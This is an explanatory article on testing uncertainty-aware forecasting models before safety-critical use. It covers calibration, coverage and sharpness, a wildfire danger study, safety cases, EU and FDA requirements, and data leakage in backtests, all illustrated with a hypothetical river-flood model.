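# Testing uncertainty-aware forecasting models before safety-critical use: what a proof of concept can and cannot establish

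## What an uncertainty-aware forecast is and what a proof of concept tests

An uncertainty-aware forecasting model predicts a quantity and estimates how large the error in that prediction may be. An ordinary model might predict that a river will peak at 2.6 meters tomorrow, while an uncertainty-aware one gives probabilities for all the levels the river might reach. Engineers, doctors and emergency services want such models because the most serious errors usually occur at the edges of the range. An official deciding whether to put up flood barriers needs to know the chance of an unusually high river level much more than the most likely level.

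Developers usually first try such a model in a proof of concept, a small test on recorded data from a few places over a short period. The test is meant to show that the method can work, not to establish whether anyone should rely on the model where errors can injure people.

The following example is hypothetical and deliberately simple. A model forecasts the next day's peak level of one river, and its developers tested it on records from 100 consecutive days. For each day, the model gives a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual peak with 90% probability. The actual peak fell inside the interval on 84 days. The local rule is to issue a warning whenever the model's flood probability exceeds 5%. Over the 100 days, the rule triggered warnings for both floods that occurred and six false warnings. Protection costs $50,000 each time and prevents a $1 million loss if the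 flood comes.

### What the forecast contains

On one of those days the model might give a 5% chance of a peak below 2.0 meters, 45% for 2.0 to 2.6 meters, 45% for 2.6 to 3.4 meters and 5% for anything higher. These probabilities make up the predictive distribution, which can also be a smooth curve. Cutting 5% off each end leaves the 90% prediction interval, 2.0 to 3.4 meters. The flood probability comes from the same distribution. If 2 of the 5 percentage points above 3.4 meters are for peaks above the flood level, that probability is 2% and no warning goes out.

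Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, here 84 in 100 compared with the stated 90. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) defines it the same way. According to *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024), an interval should over time cover roughly its stated percentage of observations. Over a run of only 100 days, coverage can fall a little short by chance.

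Calibration is the wider requirement that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model gives a flood probability of 10% on each of 200 days, about 20 of those days should bring a flood. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a program that looks for disease in eye scans. Eight in ten of the images it gives an 80% probability of disease should show a diseased eye. They point out that a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although the program would class neither as likely to be ill.

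A model can have good coverage and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the river had stayed inside the model's 90% intervals on exactly 90 of 100 days and had risen above the upper end on the other ten. Coverage would be perfect, but the model would have given such high water a 5% chance when it occurred 10% of the time. Underestimating the chance of high water is the most serious error a flood forecaster can make. The term "calibration" can add to the confusion because, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, writers on conformal prediction (a method described below) often use it to mean only a guarantee of average coverage.

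Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, whatever the outcomes, so it can be measured before the river peaks. An interval from 2.4 to 2.9 meters is sharper than one from 2.0 to 3.4. Neither sharpness nor calibration is very useful alone. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* observes that a forecast with all its probability on a single value is perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated. A forecaster who issues the same interval every day, based on the river's long-run record, will have good coverage in the long run but will never identify a particular day as dangerous. So the usual aim is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports true beliefs, reward both sharpness and calibration.

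### Chance and ignorance

Two days with the same rainfall, soil and gauge level can end in different peaks, because a storm drifts over one valley and misses the next. Researchers call this randomness in the outcome, given the model's inputs, aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the model itself. When records contain few large floods, much remains unknown about how the river behaves in high water, and training on more floods would reduce that uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use these terms, finds that machine-learning researchers usually take epistemic uncertainty to mean uncertainty about the model's fitted parameters, which more training data would reduce.

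The distinction helps someone facing a wide interval decide whether to pay for more data, which is worthwhile if the width comes from ignorance but not if it comes from chance. The division between the two depends on which features are measured. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can shrink the supposedly irreducible part, as a rain radar upstream would do for the river. Additional features can also increase ignorance, because they spread the data more thinly across a larger space of possible inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a second feature added to a simple classification problem.

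Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different things: the model's own uncertainty, the part of it that more data would remove, the scatter in the data, and accuracy against real outcomes. They also show that the most popular formula for splitting total uncertainty into these two parts only estimates the split that unlimited data would reveal, and that the estimate can be far off when data is limited.

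A tester can check the whole predictive distribution against outcomes, since the river either stays inside the interval or leaves it. But an outcome doesn't show how much of the uncertainty was due to chance and how much to limited knowledge. A claim about this split therefore deserves less trust than a claim about the total, and a safety argument that relies on the split needs separate evidence.

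### How models produce the uncertainty

A Gaussian process treats the unknown relation between inputs and outcome as one draw from a family of smooth curves. Given the data, it produces a normal distribution for each new input, narrow near past observations and wide far from them. An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, often the same network from different random starting values, and the spread of their forecasts measures the uncertainty. Rudner and Toner warn that all the models may give the same wrong answer, which makes the spread misleadingly small. Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from a single network by repeating the forecast many times, each time with a random part of the network's units switched off.

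The spread of an ensemble or of dropout samples reflects uncertainty about the model, so an interval based on it alone leaves out the river's own scatter. Quantile regression estimates that scatter by training the model to output percentiles directly, such as the 5th and the 95th. For the 95th, training penalizes a forecast that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Quantile regression does not reliably indicate when an input is unlike the training data. Developers can add conformal prediction to any of these methods. It sets the width of the intervals from errors on held-out data and guarantees average coverage, provided that future data come from the same process.

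Rudner and Toner conclude that no method can at present guarantee reliable uncertainty without unrealistic assumptions, which leaves careful empirical tests.

### A proof of concept for wildfires

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind. Its models estimate the danger that a fire will start the next day in a given square kilometer of the Mediterranean region. The inputs are 45 days of weather, vegetation and soil-moisture readings, plus fixed features such as slope and distance from roads. The data come from a public collection covering 2006 to 2022, which *Mesogeos* (Kondylatos, Prapas and colleagues, 2023) describes. The team trained the models on data from 2006 to 2019, validated them on 2020, and tested them on 2021 and 2022.

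The 2025 study reports 25,722 fire events, but in the dataset paper that is the total number of samples, of which 8,574 are fires of more than 30 hectares and 17,148 are places and days without fire. The test years contain 4,107 samples, including 1,369 fires.

The team compared an ordinary network with seven uncertainty-aware variants. One estimated only the noise in the fire labels. Three estimated only epistemic uncertainty. Of these, one used dropout sampling, one used an ensemble of ten networks, and one used Bayes by Backpropagation, which replaces each network weight with a probability distribution and samples from it repeatedly. The other three combined each of these methods with the noise estimate. Bayes by Backpropagation with the noise estimate performed best overall.

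| Measure | Ordinary network | Best uncertainty-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of fire predictions that were right) | 0.784 | 0.753 |
| Recall (share of fires found) | 0.741 | 0.820 |
| F1 score (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.762 | 0.785 |
| Expected calibration error (average gap between stated confidence and share of correct predictions) | 0.031 | 0.010 |

Across 1,369 fires, these figures mean about 108 more fires found and about 89 more false alarms. Kondylatos and colleagues think this trade-off is acceptable because a missed fire does more harm than a false alarm. Calibration improved considerably, with the average gap falling from three percentage points to one. The gain in F1 is less certain, because Kondylatos and colleagues had already reported an F1 of 0.786 in *Mesogeos* for a plain network of the same type with no uncertainty method. That network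 used 30 days of input instead of 45, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the size of the gain depends a good deal on the baseline.

The team also found that predictions with high uncertainty were more often wrong. When they set aside the most uncertain fifth of the test cases, the best model's F1 rose to about 0.86. But the share of fires among the remaining cases fell as they discarded more, so a model that abstained on uncertain cases would abstain disproportionately on fires. The best model's estimates of uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.91. The two estimates overlapped most in the easy cases, and the team found them more informative together in the hard ones.

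Kondylatos and colleagues state several limits, including little data on human activity and none on firefighting. They add that other natural hazards may need their own methods, and that uncertainty estimates make a forecast harder to explain to people without technical training.

### From a test score to trust

Papoutsis (2026), a co-author of the wildfire study, argues in *AI for wildfire danger forecasting at different spatiotemporal scales* that better accuracy alone is insufficient for operational use, and looks to uncertainty-aware models for much of what is missing. Such models may well provide some of it. But trusting a model because of a good test score requires four inferences, any of which can fail even if the others hold: from the sample to the population it came from, from that population to the conditions of use, from forecasts to decisions, and from decisions to outcomes.

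The river's 100 days follow one another, so that a wet fortnight enters the count as 14 days although it may be a single spell of weather. With the wildfire data the trouble is selection. Fires make up one in three of the samples, whereas the full record has a ratio of fires to non-fires of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. Suppose the network gives some square kilometer an 80% chance of fire, which is odds of 4 to 1. The odds in the sample were 1 to 2 to begin with, so the inputs raised them by a factor of 8. If the same factor applies to the real odds, the result is

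8 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 4 × 10⁻⁶,

or four chances in a million. The network may still rank places usefully, but its calibration error of 0.010 belongs to a world in which every third place burns.

Even with this correction, the result is too favorable, because the samples without fire all lie at least 62 kilometers from any fire. Kondylatos and colleagues chose that distance in *Mesogeos* to exclude places that were at high risk but happened not to burn, which are presumably the hardest cases to get right. Developers also can't rely on a formula to correct the probabilities afterwards. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that a standard correction fails for random forests, models that combine many decision trees, when they are trained on data with most of the non-fires removed. Fire agencies allocate resources partly by the expected number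 of fires, so such errors would send crews to the wrong places.

Even a faultless sample would describe only the years and places it came from. One hundred days cover little more than a season, and a river that rises from summer storms may behave differently when snow melts. Rudner and Toner mention a medical classifier that learns from one hospital's images and then fails on images from another hospital's equipment. They write that a seemingly well-calibrated model is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data. The wildfire team did test its model on later years than those it trained on, which provides real evidence on this point, but only from two years in the same region. Kondylatos and colleagues say in *Mesogeos* that operational use would require thorough evaluation across fire seasons and against the methods already in use, with wildfire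 responders involved.

A forecast can also be well calibrated and still be no help to the person who must act on it. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Probabilistic Modelling of Extreme Storm Events*, Khot, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested a network that forecasts rain over the next hour and estimates its uncertainty in a single run. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of an ensemble. But it was much worse at forecasting the heaviest rain, which matters to someone deciding whether to clear a campsite. For that rain, its critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) was 0.003, against 0.144 for the ensemble.

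The river test has a similar gap. Its 90% intervals contained the outcome on 84 days in 100, but officials act on a flood probability of 5%, which is far out in one tail, where that count gives little information. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue on general grounds that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision and the consequences of errors, so two users of one forecast may need different measures. In the wildfire study, the best model gave a fairly low danger and a high uncertainty for a fire near Madrid in July 2022. Kondylatos and colleagues read this as a reason for more caution or further investigation, but their test did not address how many crews to move in response.

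A correct warning protects people only if someone acts on it. Kondylatos and colleagues note that past disasters suggest accurate forecasts may prevent nothing if people do not understand them or do not respond. Past responses also affect the records developers use for testing. *Mesogeos* has no data on firefighting, so a fire that crews kept small makes the conditions look less dangerous than they were. The river example assumes that protection prevents $1 million in losses, which requires that the barriers hold and that crews still turn out promptly after six false warnings. The 100 days of records contain no evidence about either.

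## Stating what must be shown before use

"The model works" might mean that a river model forecast well on 100 recorded days, or that a town can safely leave its flood barriers down whenever the model gives no warning. No test can refute the statement until somebody says which of these it means. A claim that a test could refute would look more like this:

> The model's 6 p.m. forecast gives a flood probability above 5% on the day before at least nine in ten floods at the town gauge. The duty officer uses that forecast to decide whether to put up the barriers. The claim applies from October to March, provided the gauge and rain radar are working and the upstream dam is releasing water under its present rules. The test must support the claim with 95% confidence.

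Each detail prevents a model from passing the test without being useful. A model that forecasts the peak correctly only at noon on the day of the flood would fail, because crews need the night to put up the barriers. So would a model that is accurate about the average level but misses short peaks. The user and the decision matter because a farmer moving cattle off a meadow needs warning of much lower water than the officer does. The tolerated error is the share of floods that the town would accept without a warning, here one in ten. The required confidence is how sure the town must be, from the test results, that the true share is no higher.

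The tolerated error also needs a suitable measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reported it could score about as high. The river test has the same problem. The model was right on 94 of the 100 days, and its six errors were all false warnings. A model that never issued a warning would have been right on 98 days but missed both floods.

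Plain accuracy gives a missed flood and a false warning equal weight, though hardly anyone considers them equally bad. A tester can give misses more weight, but choosing that weight means comparing injuries with money, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note is itself ethically controversial. Setting separate limits for misses and false warnings avoids the need for a single relative weight. It still requires a judgment about how many of each the town should tolerate, so the officials who answer for the consequences should help set the limits.

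### Operating conditions

In aviation, a machine-learning component's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pairs this with the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system must work. For the river, the operational domain might be every winter night when the town relies on flood warnings. The model's design domain would be narrower, for instance nights with no ice at the gauge, complete radar readings for the past 24 hours and at most 80 millimeters of forecast rain. A night without radar is inside the operational domain but outside the model's design domain, so the town needs another way to decide, such as calling a hydrologist.

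Each condition must be something a person can check when the forecast comes out, such as "no ice at the gauge" rather than "normal weather". "No flood larger than those in the records" fails this test because nobody knows whether it holds until the water has peaked. The conditions must also cover combinations of inputs. A list with a separate range for each input would allow a day with both heavy rain and melting snow, even if the records contain them only on separate days.

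EASA's guidance leaves much of this work to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance offers limited help in turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its machine-learning part, and calls defining these domains a key remaining challenge.

Narrowing the conditions a claim covers makes it easier to support but less useful. If the developers exclude ice jams, their claim may become true without making the town any safer. They should therefore estimate how often each excluded condition occurs and name a fallback for when it does. The same applies to abstention, where a model gives no usable forecast for an input. In the wildfire study, abstentions would have fallen disproportionately on fires.

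### Setting the pass marks in advance

If nobody chooses a measure before the test, people can later pick whichever one supports their view. A supporter of the river model can accurately report that it warned of every flood in the test, and a critic can just as accurately report that three in four of its warnings were false. Thresholds are as easy to change once the results are known. Developers who would have insisted on coverage within five points of the stated 90% may decide, after seeing 84%, that six points is close enough.

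The remedy is for the testers to write a dated document before anyone sees the results. It names the model version, the test data, the measures and the pass mark for each. It also lists the grounds for excluding a day, because developers who know the model missed a flood will often find a reason to discount that day's gauge readings. To settle how chance variation will be treated, it states whether only the measured score must reach the pass mark or the whole range of values consistent with the data must do so. If the model fails and the developers adjust it, they need fresh data for the next attempt, because they have now used the old test data to develop the model.

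The standard a model must meet before use depends on its job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare two uses of a melanoma detector. If it replaces dermatologists' regular check-ups of high-risk patients, it should perform better than the dermatologists. If it only supplements other people's visits to their general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. Likewise, a river model that replaces the duty hydrologist must meet a higher standard than one that prompts the hydrologist to look again.

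Comparing a model with people raises further questions, such as whether to use the average practitioner or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also ask whether a system should reach the mark in every relevant subgroup. For the river, that could mean separate marks for storm floods and snowmelt floods, because a model could have a good average and still miss most of the snowmelt floods. If the model does a new job, there is no earlier performance to match, and the mark has to come from an analysis of the possible harm.

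### Six claims in order of strength

The table starts with the claim a proof of concept can best support and ends with the one that needs the most evidence. A backtest is a test on past data in which each forecast uses only what was known at the time. External validation tests a fixed model on data from a different place or a later period than its development data.

| Claim | Example for the river | Evidence it requires | What the 100 days provide |
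|---|---|---|---|
| The method can work | Warnings pick out flood days better than chance or a simple rule | A backtest that includes the simple rule | Support against chance; no comparison with a rule |
| It is calibrated on data like the test data | 90% intervals contain about 90% of peaks, and 5% flood probabilities come true about 5% of the time | Fresh records from the same river, with many separate wet spells and floods | Coverage of 84%, and too few floods to check the 5% |
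| It holds at other sites | It stays calibrated on rivers that the developers never used | External validation | Nothing, since all the data come from one river |
| It holds under named changes | It stays calibrated during snowmelt and with one rain gauge broken | Records or simulations that contain each change | Nothing, unless a change happened to occur |
| Acting on it helps | Flood losses are lower than under present practice | A comparison of decisions and losses with and without the forecasts | Nothing, since nobody acted on the forecasts |
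| Dangerous failures are rarer than a stated rate | Fewer than one flood in ten comes without a warning | Many independent floods, and an analysis of how the system could fail | Two floods, both with a warning |

The 100 days do support the claim that the method can work. Eight warnings placed at random among 100 days would include both flood days with a probability of

8/100 × 7/99 ≈ 0.006,

or about once in 180 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. But a rule such as "warn after 30 millimeters of rain" might have caught the same two floods. Without that comparison, the developers know that their model detects something and not that it adds anything.

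For calibration, the evidence is slightly unfavorable, though it takes a statistical test to judge whether the six-point shortfall in coverage could be chance.

A claim that a model still works when conditions change has to name the changes, because no test can cover them all. Snowmelt gives the model unfamiliar inputs. A new dam changes how high the river peaks after a familiar amount of rain. A model can handle one of these changes and fail on the other, so each needs its own test data.

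The claim about dangerous failures needs a stated denominator, such as forecasts, floods or years. Floods came on 2% of the days in the test, so a model that missed every flood would fail on only 2% of its forecasts. A model that missed one flood in ten would fail on 0.2% of its forecasts, which sounds excellent. A rate per flood or per year is much harder to misread.

The order reflects how much evidence the claims usually need, but a claim need not imply the ones above it or give much support to the ones below it. An officer who learns from experience that the model's 5% means 10% can make good decisions from a badly calibrated forecast. Excellent calibration on one river, meanwhile, gives little reason to expect it on the next.

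### A safety case for the river model

Someone must combine these claims into a decision about use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the parts of a safety case in Assurance 2.0, a method for writing them. A claim is a statement that something has a property, such as that a train is safe. Evidence establishes a fact that bears directly on a claim. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence and smaller claims to a larger one, and side claims contain the assumptions and further justification it relies on.

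Suppose the town council decides that it would accept having the barriers up in time for eight floods in ten. A short case for the river model might run:

1. Within its operating conditions, the model warns the officer before at least nine floods in ten.
2. Outside those conditions, a hydrologist takes over and gives warnings at least as reliably.
3. After a warning, crews have the barriers up in time at least nine times in ten.
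4. Therefore the barriers are up in time for at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of all floods, which meets the council's standard.

The case also assumes that next winter's floods will arise in the same way as the recorded ones, and that the recorded rainfall figures are the ones the model would have had at 6 p.m., not later corrections. If all of this is true, the conclusion follows. But the evidence consists of two floods, which bear only on the first step. Even a faultless model would not make up for crews who arrive in time only seven times in ten.

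Even the first step has little behind it. A model that catches only half of all floods would catch both of two floods one time in four, whereas support for nine in ten with 95% confidence would take 29 independent floods, all with warnings. Assurance 2.0 uses what it calls confirmation measures to judge the strength of such evidence. One kind compares the probability of a claim before and after the evidence comes in. Suppose an assessor first thinks it equally likely that the model catches 95% of floods or 50%. Two floods caught out of two raise the probability of the better model from 50% to

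0.95² / (0.95² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.78.

That is a real gain, but the chance that the model misses half the floods is still more than one in five. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), how much evidence is enough presumably depends on the use, and in particular on how safety-critical the system is.

### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

People who write safety cases usually want the system to go into use. They start from the conclusion and look for evidence that supports it, so a case for the river model could easily feature the two floods it caught and leave out the shortfall in coverage. The format may make this worse, since a reader can mistake a complete diagram for a complete investigation.

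*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, addresses this danger and also reports that safety cases have worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Its remedy is for writers to search for defeaters, meaning doubts and objections that could undermine the case, and to record them with the answers. They can do this by arguing for the opposite claim and building a countercase, which here would be the best available argument that the model will miss floods.

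*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. The 84% coverage is one, because if the intervals are too narrow, the flood probabilities may also be too low. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the conclusion without showing that it is false. For example, if both floods came from the same storm, the model may still be good, but it has been tested on only one flood-producing storm. The paper also includes personal bias as a possible source of doubt.

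According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the writers must then defeat each recorded doubt, mitigate it or accept it as a residual risk. The dates of the two floods may defeat the doubt about the storm. Having a hydrologist review every forecast above 2% might mitigate the doubt about the narrow intervals, although this new procedure would need its own test. If the records contain no ice jam, analysing them can't remove the doubt about ice jams, so the council must either accept that risk openly or not use the model in freezing weather.

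In that paper's worked example, there is doubt about the evidence that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. The paper assumes, for the sake of the exercise, that only a minor doubt remains. A real case would need evidence that the remaining doubt is minor.

This reply only partly answers the objection. A record of doubts gives an outside reader something to check, but writers who choose the doubts can choose easy ones, so the countercase should come from someone who gains nothing from approval. *Assurance 2.0* also aims for deductively valid reasoning, with inductive steps only where they are absolutely necessary. A case about forecasts can achieve this only by turning its inductive step into an assumption, as the river case does with next winter's floods. This makes the deduction valid, but the assumption is as uncertain as the inductive step was.

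### Legal requirements and guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, who develop them and place them on the market, to set pass marks in advance, although this duty does not apply yet. Under paragraph 8 of Article 9, as given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The article does not specify the thresholds. It also requires providers to run a risk management system, in which they identify risks, adopt measures against them and evaluate further risks that monitoring reveals after release. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu limits this to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

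Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy here means the ability to perform the intended task, and that the Act prescribes neither a metric nor a number. Providers must document and justify their metrics, and report the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases they may assess their own compliance. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is still in draft, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and let providers decide how much error is acceptable. Following the standard would be voluntary, but providers that did so would be presumed to comply with the law.

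The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were late. The requirements now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, to AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but a system intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. Most flood warning services are public, so the 2030 date may matter more to them than the earlier ones.

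It is less clear whether a river model is high-risk at all. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, says that one of the main ways a system can fall into the category is as a "safety component". The 2026 regulation defines this as a component that fulfills a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure endangers people or property. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. Software that merely assists users or improves efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A forecast that helps control a reservoir's gates is probably more likely to qualify than one on a town's website, though both serve to prevent harm. Developers should settle the question before the test, because the answer determines what they must document.

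The same requirements apply to aviation indirectly, because under EU law the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. To that end, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The notice is general and not binding. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

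In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This evidence includes robustness tests, monitoring, representative data and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. EASA states this demand in general terms and gives no numerical threshold for it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include models that forecast a patient's condition. Its guidance on AI describes what it recommends, and the agency states that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities" (quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens).

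The broadest of these documents, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, was announced in the Federal Register and released as a draft in January 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices*, the draft recommends that manufacturers submit a device description, performance validation and a risk management plan. These recommendations don't set a minimum performance score. An FDA agenda lists a final version among its planned guidance, so manufacturers should check which version is current before relying on the draft.

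The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes how it will modify a device and assess each modification. A similar plan would be useful for a river model that its developers retrain every spring. The plan could state which parts of the model may change, which tests the developers will repeat and which pass marks the new version must reach before the town switches to it. Without one, by the second winter, the evidence in the safety case would concern a model that the town no longer uses.

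## Building a test set that resembles use

A written claim and a pass mark define what the river model must do. Passing is meaningful only if the test data resemble real use. Most importantly, each test forecast must use only the information that would be available in practice.

The surest way to achieve this is to issue forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard but note that it can take months or years. At the recorded rate of two floods in 100 days, the town would wait about eight winters for the 29 floods its claim requires. Developers therefore usually start with a backtest on past records.

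### Replaying the record in order

For the river model, a backtest has five steps:

1. Fix the issue time. The duty officer acts on the 6 p.m. forecast, so every test forecast has a 6 p.m. cutoff.
2. Gather only the inputs that had arrived by then, in the form they had then. A rainfall total that came in at 7 p.m. stays out. If the model uses a prediction of tomorrow's rain, the test needs the archived prediction, because the rain that actually fell is better information than the officer will ever have.
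3. Train the model on days whose peaks were already known. At 6 p.m. on a Tuesday this means days up to Monday, since Tuesday's peak may still be to come.
4. Forecast Wednesday's peak and store the whole predictive distribution.
5. Move to 6 p.m. on Wednesday and repeat until the record ends.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that forecasters widely regard such rolling tests as best practice. They add that testers can save effort by training the model once and moving only the forecast date. The backtest should follow the retraining schedule planned for real use, so developers who intend to retrain the model every spring should do the same in the backtest.

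A common shortcut is to pick the test days at random and train on the rest. This works for photographs of unrelated objects, but high water comes in spells. Here is one storm under both methods:

| Day | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (meters) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Random split | training | training | test | training | training |
| Backtest, 6 p.m. on day 42 | training | inputs until 6 p.m. | forecast | unknown | unknown |

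Under the random split, the model trains on the peaks of days 42 and 44. The inputs for those days resemble those for day 43 because the same rain has soaked the same ground. A flexible model can therefore forecast between 2.7 and 2.8 meters for day 43 and come within 30 centimeters of the truth without having learned anything about how rain becomes a flood. At 6 p.m. on day 42, neither of those peaks was known yet, and the last complete peak was 1.9 meters.

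Nearly every test day gets this help. If the developers draw 20 of the 100 days at random, the probability that a test day in the middle of the record has at least one neighbor in the training data is

1 − (19/99 × 18/98) ≈ 0.96.

### Leaks that survive the right order

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship is absent in real use, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. Testing the model only on days later than those it was trained on prevents just one kind of leakage.

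Revised data are the hardest leak to notice. After a flood, technicians may find that debris had blocked the gauge and replace the 6 p.m. reading with a better estimate. A test on the corrected record then gives the model a reading that nobody had that evening. Paleka and colleagues cite the example of Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for strictly reconstructing historical data, including revisions, as they stood at the time. If the gauge operator kept only corrected values, no one can do this for past years, so the developers should start archiving the raw readings now.

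Preprocessing can also put information from later days into earlier inputs. If developers fill a gap in the gauge record by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, the filled values depend on the later reading, which may come from the flood itself. Scaling the inputs by their highest values over the whole record is a milder case of the same mistake, and so is choosing which inputs to keep by looking at all 100 days. Developers should make these calculations and choices using only the training days, and redo them each time the forecast date moves.

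When a forecast covers more than a day, the outcomes of the last training examples can overlap the test period. If a model forecasts the highest level over the coming week, the outcome for its day 80 training example covers days 81 to 87. A test that starts on day 81 would share those days with the training data. The remedy is to train only on examples whose whole outcome is known by the time the test starts, which here means leaving out the last seven examples before it.

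The same patient or machine can end up in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a tissue-image study that used different images of the same patients for training and testing, although its claim was about new patients. A model can do well in such a test by recognizing the patient. To prevent this, the developers must keep all of a patient's images, or all of a machine's readings, in one set. The river model can legitimately be trained on earlier records from the river it is tested on, because the town will use it only on that river.

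Some inputs reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The river equivalent would be a log of barrier call-outs that includes calls made after 6 p.m.

The last leak is tuning on the test set. Garza and Rosillo (2026), in *Impermanent*, list choosing a model by its test scores among the ways that fixed benchmarks inflate performance. Suppose the developers try five versions of the river model, each of which catches only half of all floods. If their successes are independent, the probability that at least one version catches both floods in the record is

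1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76.

The winner would look perfect even though it was no better than the others. Developers therefore need a separate validation period for such choices, between the training and test periods, as in the wildfire study.

Someone who must judge a test without access to the code can ask how the developers built the test set, where the time boundary lies and what fraction of the test examples nearly duplicate training examples. Pandey (2026) suggests these questions in *Your ML model passed every test*.

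### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that document errors in research based on machine learning. They could not search systematically because different fields use different words for the same mistakes. They found 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected studies. All 22 reviews documented leakage.

The survey presents its count as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews had examined only the text of the studies and not the code. It doesn't show what share of all research has leakage, since it gathered papers that had already found errors. Its definition of leakage also includes unrepresentative test samples, which earlier work had not counted.

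Their own case study is stronger evidence, because they corrected the errors and reran the analyses. A search for research on predicting civil wars found 124 papers, of which 12 made predictions, tested them on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four to claim that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

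After correction, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected both kinds of model, but that complex models tended to fit the spurious patterns more easily. Leakage can therefore change which model scores best, as well as raise all the models' scores.

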